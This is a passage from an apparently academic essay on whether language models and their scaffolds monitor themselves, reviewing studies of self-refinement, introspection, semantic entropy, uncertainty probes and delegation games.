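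Both sides accept that the room's answers are good and disagree about understanding. Self-knowledge in the functional sense requires only accurate and usable information, so Searle's argument gives little reason to deny that a model with its tests has such information about its output. But his memorising step is a useful way to tell the system's abilities from the model's. At present, only the system catches the Sunday error. The bare model might catch it in a single call if developers trained it to work through the dozen tests in its own written reasoning, much as Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's writings.

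Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, argues mathematically that a model with an indexed file store is "a different cognitive system" rather than just a model with a tool. A model can process only what fits in its context window, so Mainen treats each call as reading one page from a store of *N* pages. Without an index, finding an item takes *N* reads in the worst case and (*N* + 1)/2 on average. With an index that divides the store *b* ways at every level, it takes at most ⌈log_*b* *N*⌉ + 1 reads. For a million pages and *b* = 100, that is about 500,000 reads on average without the index and at most four with it. The gap widens if the model adds a page at each step of a long task. Over *T* steps, the total number of reads grows roughly as *T*² without an index and as *T* log *T* with one.

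Mainen tested this by having GPT-4o-mini look up random codes in a store of 500 items, ten to a page. The model read a median of 21 pages without an index and one with it. When Mainen shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, which shows the model was relying on the index. The more capable GPT-5.4 could find an item in sorted pages in five reads without an index, but it also needed only one read with an index.

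These results show that studying a model alone isn't enough to predict how well it will perform with a store, but they don't show that the two make up one cognitive system. A reader with a card catalogue finds a book much faster than one who walks along the shelves, and Rupert could accept that and still insist that the catalogue is a tool.

Mainen adds that the store extends the system only if the model consults it, and GPT-4o-mini sometimes didn't. When the store held 200 encyclopedia facts behind a two-level index, the model's accuracy was 27%, compared with 95% for 200 random codes. In most runs it never opened a page of facts, and generated answers from its training until it used up its token allowance. The redundancy problem left this case open, where a model ignores its store because it seems to know the answer already. Mainen attributes the failure to the familiar content, but that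 can't be the whole explanation, because the model scored 100% on 200 such facts with a simpler one-level index.

Mainen recommends that models build indexes and that ordinary code search them. This is probably good engineering, but if the code also determined when to search, the agency problem would return.

### Weights, hardware, conversation or system

David Chalmers, Clark's co-author on Otto, considers what a user talks to in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He avoids the question of whether models have real beliefs by speaking of quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as if it had the belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his admission that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some about the apartment.

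Chalmers attributes the quasi-beliefs to the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation's history from the last. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* relays his comparison with an online shopping cart, which also runs on many machines. Chalmers rejects the weights because they are an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation, and they produce very different behaviour in different conversations. He also rejects any particular piece of hardware, since it may serve many users at once, and a service may send successive messages in one conversation to different data centres. A single virtual instance is a better candidate, but some services switch models partway through a conversation.

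Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue in *Where is the Mind?* that a change of model brings a new mind. As a model processes text, it stores internal results for each token and uses them later. These results can include a plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit", formed before the word appears. A replacement model receives the transcript but not the stored results, so it may end the line with "habit" instead. Jonathan Birch had argued that the links between processing steps are too thin to support a lasting subject. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he overlooked these internal connections.

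They also suggest using personas, the stable characters a model adopts, to pick out a subject. Congdon is sceptical of anything that relies on quasi-beliefs, because a user can reverse them by asking the model to play a villain.

The candidates differ in what they could know about the faulty working-days function:

| Candidate | What it could know |
|---|---|
| Weights | At most a general tendency to miscount dates |
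| One piece of hardware | Nothing lasting, since the next message may go elsewhere |
| Virtual instance | The function, and the failed test if the program pastes it into the prompt |
| Thread | The same, even after a change of model |
| Model and scaffold | The failed test, whether or not the model receives it |

The thread depends on the scaffold because a program passes the history to the model and determines what else goes into the prompt. A failed test or a saved note can affect the model only if the program includes it in the prompt.

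Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, make a similar distinction between stored and active information. A privacy rule in a memory store is inactive until it can influence the model's next call. An agent may therefore correctly answer separate questions about its name, role and rules, yet never have all three active at once when it acts. Perrier and Bennett propose two scores: the share of time windows in which every item is active at some point, and the share in which all the items are active at the same step. The second score can never be higher than the first.

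By this standard, an agent needs more than a saved note that it miscounts periods starting on a Sunday. If the program retrieves the note only when a user asks about the agent's weaknesses, the agent will describe the problem accurately and then make the same mistake in the next date function it writes.

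## A second call that criticises the first

A program can have a model check an answer without tests, search results or any other outside information. The program calls the model once for an answer, again to find faults in that answer, and a third time to write a version that addresses them. It can repeat the last two calls. The program triggers the check, and the first answer reaches the second call only as text in a prompt. People still usually describe this as the model correcting itself, because every reply comes from the same weights.

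### What passes between the calls

The best-known version of the loop comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. It uses one model *M* and three fixed prompts, each with worked examples:

- The first call produces a draft, *y*₀ = *M*(draft prompt, *x*), where *x* is the task.
- The second produces feedback on the latest draft, *f*ₜ = *M*(feedback prompt, *x*, *y*ₜ).
- The third produces a revision, *y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(revision prompt, *x*, *y*₀, *f*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *f*ₜ).

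The feedback call receives only the task and the latest draft, but the revision call also receives every earlier draft and comment. The loop runs for at most four rounds. In one example, the model wrote a function that added the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time. The feedback described this as slow and suggested the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which the revision used.

The loop helped a lot with style and helpfulness. In a dialogue task, the preference score for GPT-4's replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. But the loop barely helped with school mathematics, where GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

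*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory that lasts from one attempt to the next. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. A third component, also a language model, receives the attempt and its score and writes a note about what went wrong. The program puts the latest notes, usually one to three, into the actor's next prompt.

The evaluator was often not a language model. On 134 household tasks in a text-based game, a simple rule detected failure if the agent had repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or had taken more than 30 actions. With this rule, the agent completed 130 tasks. The baseline agent also restarted whenever the rule fired, but without a note, and its success rate was 22 percentage points lower. So the notes helped, although ordinary code detected the failures. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require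 facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one.

### Being told which answers were wrong

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined how much of the reported improvement depended on such help. They used the same three steps (answer, review, new answer) for up to two rounds. In one condition, the program had the correct answers and stopped as soon as the model's answer was correct. In the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

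| Model and test | First answer | With correct answers known | One round without them | Two rounds without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

A program that has the correct answers never prompts the model to reconsider a right one, so the loop can fix wrong answers without spoiling right ones. Under this rule, even a model that picked another option at random would improve on a multiple-choice test. Without the labels, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 mathematics problems and 100 HotpotQA questions, so its first drop in mathematics amounts to eight problems. But scores also fell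 for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and with different wordings of the review prompt.

The loop did sometimes work. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 first applied the reduction twice and got $18, then found the mistake on review and corrected the total to $24. But Huang and colleagues concluded that models could not reliably tell which of their answers needed correcting.

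Huang and colleagues also found a problem with one of the Self-Refine tasks, writing a text that used 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt didn't clearly require all of them, but the feedback prompt included an instruction to identify any that were missing. When the researchers put the requirement in the first prompt, a single call covered 81.8% of the concepts, compared with 67.0% for the original loop. Adding the loop to the better prompt lowered coverage to 75.1%. So the second call in the original experiment probably helped by supplying an instruction that the first call lacked.

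### Repaired and spoiled answers

More recent results are less uniformly negative. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), 29 open-weight models revised their answers without outside information. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on a reading test, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

The net effect depends on how often the model was right to begin with:

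change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*

Here *A* is the accuracy of the first answers, *R* is the share of wrong answers that the revision corrects, and *H* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If *A* is 95% and *H* is 2%, the revision must correct 38% of the wrong answers to keep accuracy from falling. If *A* is 50% and *H* is still 2%, correcting 2% is enough. A stronger model can therefore gain less from the loop even if it is a better critic.

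Llama-3.1-8B had one of the largest gains, with its accuracy in mathematics rising from 17.4% to 43.0% as 381 answers were repaired and 44 spoiled. But 17.4% is far below what this model normally scores when it writes out its working, so the second call may have helped mainly by giving it another chance to reason. If so, the comparison is unfair in the same way as the one Huang and colleagues found in the concepts task. Zhang also tried five wordings of the revision prompt on the reading test. All five lowered average accuracy, and forceful instructions to change the answer spoiled more answers than they repaired.

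*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports improvements on several kinds of task, most consistently where answers are easy to verify. This makes sense, because checking whether a sentence contains a required word is much easier than checking a chain of reasoning. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) divided the prompt into planning, monitoring and evaluation, and successful self-corrections tripled in models with eight billion parameters. That figure doesn't measure the net effect, because it leaves out right answers that the models changed to wrong ones.

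Training a model to criticise doesn't necessarily make the second call useful either. *Critique-Coder* (2025) describes a programming model that became better at writing code after such training. But when the model wrote ten solutions to each problem and criticised each one 64 times, choosing the solution with the most favourable critiques brought no improvement. The training seems to have improved the model's reasoning before it answers, so by the single-call standard the benefit belongs to the bare model.

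### Reflection as one part of five

Developers often add reflection to a scaffold along with other parts, which makes its effect hard to isolate. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five parts: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Reflection here was a short instruction in the system prompt, not a separate critic call. After each observation, the model was to ask itself whether it had learned anything useful and whether to search differently.

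| Model and test | Tools only | Tools and reflection | All five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, HotpotQA (average of ten runs) | 0.233 | 0.193 | 0.177 |
| Llama 70B, HotpotQA (one run) | 0.369 | 0.441 | 0.372 |
| Llama 8B, school mathematics (one run) | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The same instruction lowered the smaller model's score on HotpotQA and raised its score in mathematics. It also seemed to help the larger model on HotpotQA, though a single run of 100 questions is weak evidence. Liu tried eight combinations on HotpotQA with Claude Haiku 4.5. Those with one to five parts scored almost the same, from 0.395 to 0.398.

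Liu ran every combination, which made it possible to calculate each part's Shapley value, the average change in score from adding it to every possible set of the others. For the 8B model, reflection's value was 0.004 on HotpotQA and 0.065 in mathematics, compared with 0.177 and 0.194 for tools. The tool figures are somewhat inflated because the tool instructions also contained the command for submitting an answer. Even so, a better score from an agent with a reflection step is poor evidence that reflection caused the improvement, unless someone has also run the agent without it.

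### Replacing the critic

If the second call finds a real mistake, it may have used special knowledge of how the model arrived at the answer, or it may have read the answer as any competent reviewer would. A replacement test, in which the experimenter sends the same answer and review prompt to a different model, can help separate these explanations. If the other model finds the mistakes just as well, the result gives no reason to think that the original critic used special knowledge.

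*ACT as Human* (2025) compares a model's criticism of its own answers with criticism by other models. GPT-4o correctly answered about 70% of a set of questions about medical images. A critic then chose which 30% of the answers a person should correct. As the critic, GPT-4o found 160 of its own errors, while five other models found between 149 and 170, and random selection found 85. All six critics did much better than random selection, but it made little difference whether the critic had written the answers.

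*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares reviews of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated, with 150 planted errors. Claude reviewed them either in the conversation that had produced them or in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed them separately. On a measure that combines errors found with the accuracy of the reports, Claude scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a fresh session. Neither that difference nor the one between the fresh Claude session and GPT-5.4 was statistically significant. A different model was not always a better critic, since the lightweight Gemini model scored lower than Claude did in the original conversation.

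Critics that find similar numbers of errors can find different ones. Of the errors that Claude or GPT-5.4 found, only 41.2% were found by both. One review by each model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so part of the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer than Claude.

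A bigger limitation for the question of self-knowledge is that the errors were planted. Claude did not make them while writing, so even perfect access to its own earlier uncertainty might not have revealed them. The experiment is therefore better at comparing reviewers than at detecting special access. Song also had only transcribed records of Claude's reviews, not the raw output, and excluded one run because its origin was doubtful.

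A model may even be a worse critic of its own work than of other models' work. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), critics judged the steps in models' reasoning about audio recordings, and only two of the critics did better on their own reasoning than on that of other models. *AudioProcessBench* suggests that whatever led a model to make a flawed assumption may also lead it to accept that assumption when it reviews the answer.

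### Evidence for and against privileged access

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). They asked a model to predict features of its own output, such as the second character, without writing out any reasoning. If the model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". They trained both this model and a second one on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour, then compared the two models' predictions on new sets of prompts.

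Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama's behaviour 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama was right about GPT-4o's behaviour 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More training data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

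In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude, without giving it any new questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. They suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property it was asked about. This would also explain why the method failed for long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story the model would write.

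*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models and reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers measured what each model "knows" about grammar directly, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two nearly identical sentences, and then asked it which sentence was better. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match another model's.

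A model's answers might match its own probabilities best only because no other model is as similar to it. So Song, Mahowald and Hu included models that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training, and controlled statistically for similarity. They found no extra advantage for a model's own probabilities. The correlation between answers and probabilities was also low, never above 0.25, even though the models usually chose the grammatical sentence. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

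The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Song, Mahowald and Hu didn't train their models to report on themselves, and before such training the models in *Looking Inward* did little or no better than always guessing the most common answer. The dispute is over what the training shows. Song, Mahowald and Hu object that Binder and colleagues didn't control for how similar the models were, so GPT-4o may have failed to predict Llama because the two models work differently. Comparing two very similar models, both trained this way, would be a fairer test.

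The same objection applies to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which found that a model's explanations of its answers predict its behaviour better than explanations by other models that gave the same answers. None of the other models came from the same family as the first. By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's answers. Each model predicted these effects on the other as well as the other predicted them on itself.

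A critic most needs to know whether an answer is right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were correct. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Binder and colleagues found a similar result when models predicted whether Llama would change its answer if asked "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions were 74.5% accurate, and GPT-4o's were 76.5% accurate. Fine-tuned models may have some privileged access to short outputs they are about to produce, but these results give little sign that it helps them judge finished answers.

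### People reread their work too

One might reply that people also check their work by rereading it. An author who rereads her essay is monitoring her own work, even if a colleague might find as many mistakes. If failing the replacement test disqualified the second call, it would seem to disqualify the author too.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man can now correctly report that he has a fever, but he learned it from a thermometer that the experimenter could read just as well. The paper proposes to count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less.

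They tested this with temperature in a different sense, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. Models asked to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was, and they judged their own setting no better than other models did. The test is harsh because the software applies the setting after the network has produced its probabilities. The network can only infer the setting from the text, so the failure doesn't show that models lack access to states inside the network.

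By the thermometer standard, rereading alone isn't introspection for people either. It can still be monitoring, since the author forms a judgement about her own work. But she can usually also draw on her memory of writing it. She may remember that she guessed a date, or that she rewrote a paragraph three times and was never happy with it, which a colleague wouldn't know unless she mentioned it.

A fresh critic call has no such memory. The program could give it the model's written reasoning, but it could give another model the same text. A critic call that continues the original conversation is a better candidate for special access. When the same weights process the same text again, they can reproduce the internal results from the first call, including any trace of uncertainty, which a different model can't do. A good test would use the model's own mistakes and give a second model the full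 conversation. Claude's reviews in the original conversation don't show whether it has special access, because the errors were planted.

If a second call reads the working-days function and notices the mistake about Sundays, the model deserves credit for reading code well, just as it would if another model had written the function. A writer who finds the same kind of mistake in several of her essays may also learn that she tends to make it. A model can carry such a lesson into later calls only through a stored note, as in Reflexion.

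## Confidence computed by comparing many answers

A program can also estimate how reliable an answer is by sending the model the same question several times and comparing the replies. The calls are separate, and none of them contains any indication that there were others. If the replies agree, the program accepts the answer. If they don't, it can warn the user, search the web or pass the question to a stronger model.

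### From ten answers to one number

Replies to the same prompt differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model that named the target of the drug sotorasib correctly in some replies and wrongly in others. They call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. Comparing the wording of the replies wouldn't detect them reliably, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy therefore measures disagreement in meaning:

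1. The program samples several answers to the question, typically ten.
2. It groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model makes this judgement.
3. It calculates *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of a group and the sum runs over all the groups.

To estimate *p*, the program can add up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in a group, then rescale the groups' totals to sum to 1. Without access to those probabilities, it can use the share of answers in the group, which worked about as well.

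Suppose a program asks ten times when a bridge opened, and gets 1932 seven times, 1933 twice and 1930 once. *H* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The formula doesn't depend on when the bridge really opened. If all ten answers agree, the single group has *p* = 1 and *H* = 0. Ten different answers give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by this maximum so that scores from different numbers of samples are comparable, which would turn 0.80 into 0.35.

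Farquhar and colleagues tested whether entropy predicted which answers were wrong, using six models and five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and simple mathematics. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. A method that showed the model its sampled answers and asked whether the most likely one was true scored 0.698.

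They also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 fairly obscure people. The biographies contained 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. The program turned each claim into questions, collected three new answers to each question and measured the disagreement. Measuring disagreement detected false claims much better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models "just don't know they know what they don't know."

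The method can also report uncertainty when answers differ only in precision. In one case, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The grouping step treated these as different, so the program flagged a correct answer.

### Compared with asking for confidence

More recent models do better when asked directly how sure they are. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers measured agreement as the share of replies that gave the most common answer. Most of the 17 tasks were multiple-choice, so replies rarely needed to be grouped by meaning. To combine stated confidence from several calls, the researchers averaged the figures that came with the most common answer.

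| AUROC by type of task | Stated confidence, one call | Stated confidence, eight calls | Agreement, two calls | Agreement, eight calls | Both combined, two calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

On average, one statement of confidence was more informative than agreement between two replies, and it took half as many calls. Agreement did better with the same number of calls in some areas, such as law and a small set of competition mathematics problems. Combining the two signals with two calls beat either signal with eight, so each must contain information that the other lacks. The first column of figures describes a single call, while the other columns depend on a program that collects and combines the replies.

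These results are compatible with the earlier ones, which came from older models and free-form questions. Del and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may already consider and discard several answers within one reply, so further replies add less. In a comparison with equal numbers of tokens, agreement was indeed less informative when one of the models reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly.

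### Errors that every answer shares

Comparing answers can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If ten calls for the working-days function all produce code that miscounts when it starts from a Sunday, the entropy is 0 and the program accepts the code. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such mistakes from their definition of confabulation, but a user would still want to know about them.

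*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the model reasoned. On one mathematics test, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the model was usually wrong, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so taking the most common answer improved accuracy by about as much with reasoning as without it.

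The damage is clearer when the aim is to detect errors. Althoubi cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues, who drew fifteen answers per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for errors that all fifteen shared. The second figure is below chance because a mistake repeated in every sample has lower entropy than many correct answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found only a weak correlation between agreement and correctness. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a hard science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

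Some of these errors can be detected from the network's internal activations. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy scored 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models often repeat with confidence. Probes of the internal activations scored 0.77 to 0.92. A program might also check the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, which *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests could be low even when every sample agrees. But Althoubi found that a high probability for the answer predicted correctness in the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning off and error with reasoning on, so this signal also needs care.

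### A spread that no single call contains

Entropy is more plausibly about the model than criticism is. Criticism of the working-days function is about the same code even if a different model reviews it, but if a different model answers the question about the bridge, the program measures that model's uncertainty instead. The split of 7, 2 and 1 is therefore evidence of how the original model tends to answer. The model has this tendency even if nobody asks the question more than once, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it.

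But this doesn't mean the model knows about the tendency, because each call produces one answer with no record of the other nine. Suppose a doctor asks a patient ten times where he was born, and the patient, who forgets every conversation within a minute, confidently names three different towns. The doctor learns that the patient is unsure of his birthplace, which the patient himself doesn't realize. The scaffold is like the doctor, except that it uses a second model to decide which answers mean the same thing. The score of 0.790 therefore measures the whole system, including how well the second model makes those decisions.

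One-token answers are a partial exception. If the model has to reply A, B, C or D immediately, the network calculates a probability for each letter in a single step. But the software then picks one letter, and only that letter goes into the text. With longer answers, or when the model reasons first, no single step gives a probability for every possible answer.

A model might still be able to describe the spread of its own answers if asked. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested this by asking models to summarise all the answers they might give to a question, including which were more likely. They scored each summary by how well it could replace 50 sampled answers when another model filled in missing words in new answers. Qwen2.5-72B's ordinary answer scored 91, where lower is better, and a summary it wrote after reasoning about the possibilities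 scored 96. When the program drew 20 samples and gave them to the same model to summarise, the score improved to 84. Four models trained specifically to reason showed the same pattern.

For 36% of the questions, the reasoned summary mentioned several possible answers even though the model's actual answers all agreed. So the model could produce plausible alternatives, but couldn't reliably tell which of them it would give.

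The result depended on the samples, which someone else could have read. Kirchhof and colleagues gave people samples from Qwen2.5-72B to summarise, and these people's summaries scored 90, compared with 88 for a model's summaries on the same questions. The model is like the sleeping man, who learned of his fever from a thermometer that anyone could read.

### Reading the spread from one pass

The case for crediting the model would be stronger if the uncertainty were present in a single call. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, found good evidence that it is. They sampled ten answers to each of many questions, labelled each question as high or low in semantic entropy, and trained probes to predict the label from the network's activations during one answer. The probes predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, and did almost as well using activations from the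 end of the question, before the model began to answer.

A probe might succeed by recognising the type of question. One of the test sets contained many yes-no questions, which leave little room for disagreement, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that this explains some very high scores there. They therefore ran another test, adding to each trivia question a passage that contained the answer. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had not been trained on such passages. The probe was therefore probably responding to something related to the model's uncertainty, though it was still worse than full sampling at detecting wrong answers.

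In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had earlier trained a model to produce such an estimate itself. They added an output to the network, called P(IK) for the probability that "I know" the answer. To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the target. They adjusted the weights of the whole network, not just those of the new output.

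The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. After the same training it scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage, and its probabilities were often badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. The estimate did change appropriately with new information. Adding an encyclopedia article with the answer to the prompt raised P(IK) from 18% to 78% on a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013.

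P(IK) could measure only how hard a question is for models in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training text, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions it got right. They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. B predicted its own successes better than A did, but the two predicted A's successes equally well. So P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but much of that information is probably about the question.

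This output belongs to the bare model, but it is separate from the output that produces text. The network can give a question a P(IK) of 18% and then answer it in a confident tone, unless a program reads the number and intervenes.

### Information the model doesn't use

A person's blood contains information about her cholesterol, but until a laboratory measures it, she doesn't know her level and can't change her diet in response. A probe similarly measures information inside a model. Researchers choose what the probe should detect, supply the labels and train it to find a pattern. Its success shows that the pattern exists, but not that the pattern affects the model's statements about its own reliability.

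The network uses these activations to calculate its answers, and they may well be why the answers vary. For this to count as monitoring, though, the information must also affect something else, such as whether the model expresses doubt, looks something up or declines to answer. Oh and Gobet (2025) argue in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* that signals of difficulty inside models have little influence on how the models generate answers, but report no experiments of their own.

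In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's activations for questions it answered hesitantly, then subtracted the average for questions it answered confidently. The difference is a direction in the model's activation space. Adding more of this direction made the model hedge, and removing it made the model more assertive. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar effect in another model.

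If a model's uncertainty shaped its wording, the doubt it expressed should rise and fall with semantic entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions, 0.38 on a set of search queries and 0.05 on a third set. The last figure probably exaggerates the gap, because the model declined to answer 43% of those questions, and ten answers of "I don't know" express great doubt but have an entropy of 0. Still, many false answers had high entropy and an assertive tone. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a mismatch in Qwen2.5-14B. The model's stated confidence usually rose with the probability it gave its answer, but its relation to low entropy across the options was weaker and often reversed.

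Ji and colleagues then adjusted the doubt direction during each answer to match the model's semantic entropy. Llama's rate of confident false answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3%. Its refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and its correct answers fell slightly, from 48.5% to 46.4%. The model expressed doubt more appropriately, but an outside procedure determined how much doubt to add.

Training could remove the need for that procedure. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a method by Xu and colleagues, who sampled many answers from a model, had GPT-4 summarise them and trained the model to write such summaries itself. If a model trained this way could accurately describe the spread of its answers to new questions in a single call, the ability would belong to the bare model, even though a scaffold had produced the training examples.

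## A scaffold that acts on the model's own confidence

A program can also find out how sure a model is by asking it. The model then monitors itself, and the program controls what happens next by accepting the answer, asking for another or passing the question on. This is useful only if the model's confidence is a fair guide to its correctness and the model wouldn't have acted on that confidence without help.

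### Confidence and control within a single call

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) borrows a method from research on animals, which can't report how sure they are but can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model receives a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a fictional teammate. The team's goal is to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt also contains 50 earlier questions and shows which ones the teammate got right. A model that can tell what it knows should keep the questions it is likely to answer correctly and delegate the others.

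The models, released between February 2024 and August 2025, had already answered the same questions without a teammate. Ackerman calculated how well their earlier correctness predicted the decision to answer, after removing the effect of visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's topic and length. This partial correlation has a maximum of 1, and the highest value for any model on any of four question sets was 0.3. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities, the best model reached nearly 0.5. Entropy is a fairer measure for a model that acts on its uncertainty when that uncertainty predicts correctness poorly.

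Newer models generally did better. But playing well also requires a model to compare its own chances with its teammate's, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member. The gain was 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, which Ackerman suspects is a habit from training. Others relied on misleading cues. For example, several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

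In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman tells a model that its earlier answer was wrong and asks for a different one, without showing it the earlier answer. To succeed, the model has to predict what it would have answered and choose something else. Ackerman compared the results with those from a neutral prompt, which said that the earlier answer had been lost in transmission. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models whose changes on both multiple-choice sets couldn't be explained by guessing, choosing implausible options or answering more randomly. They weren't the models that did best at delegating, so judging one's chances of being right and predicting one's answer may be separate abilities.

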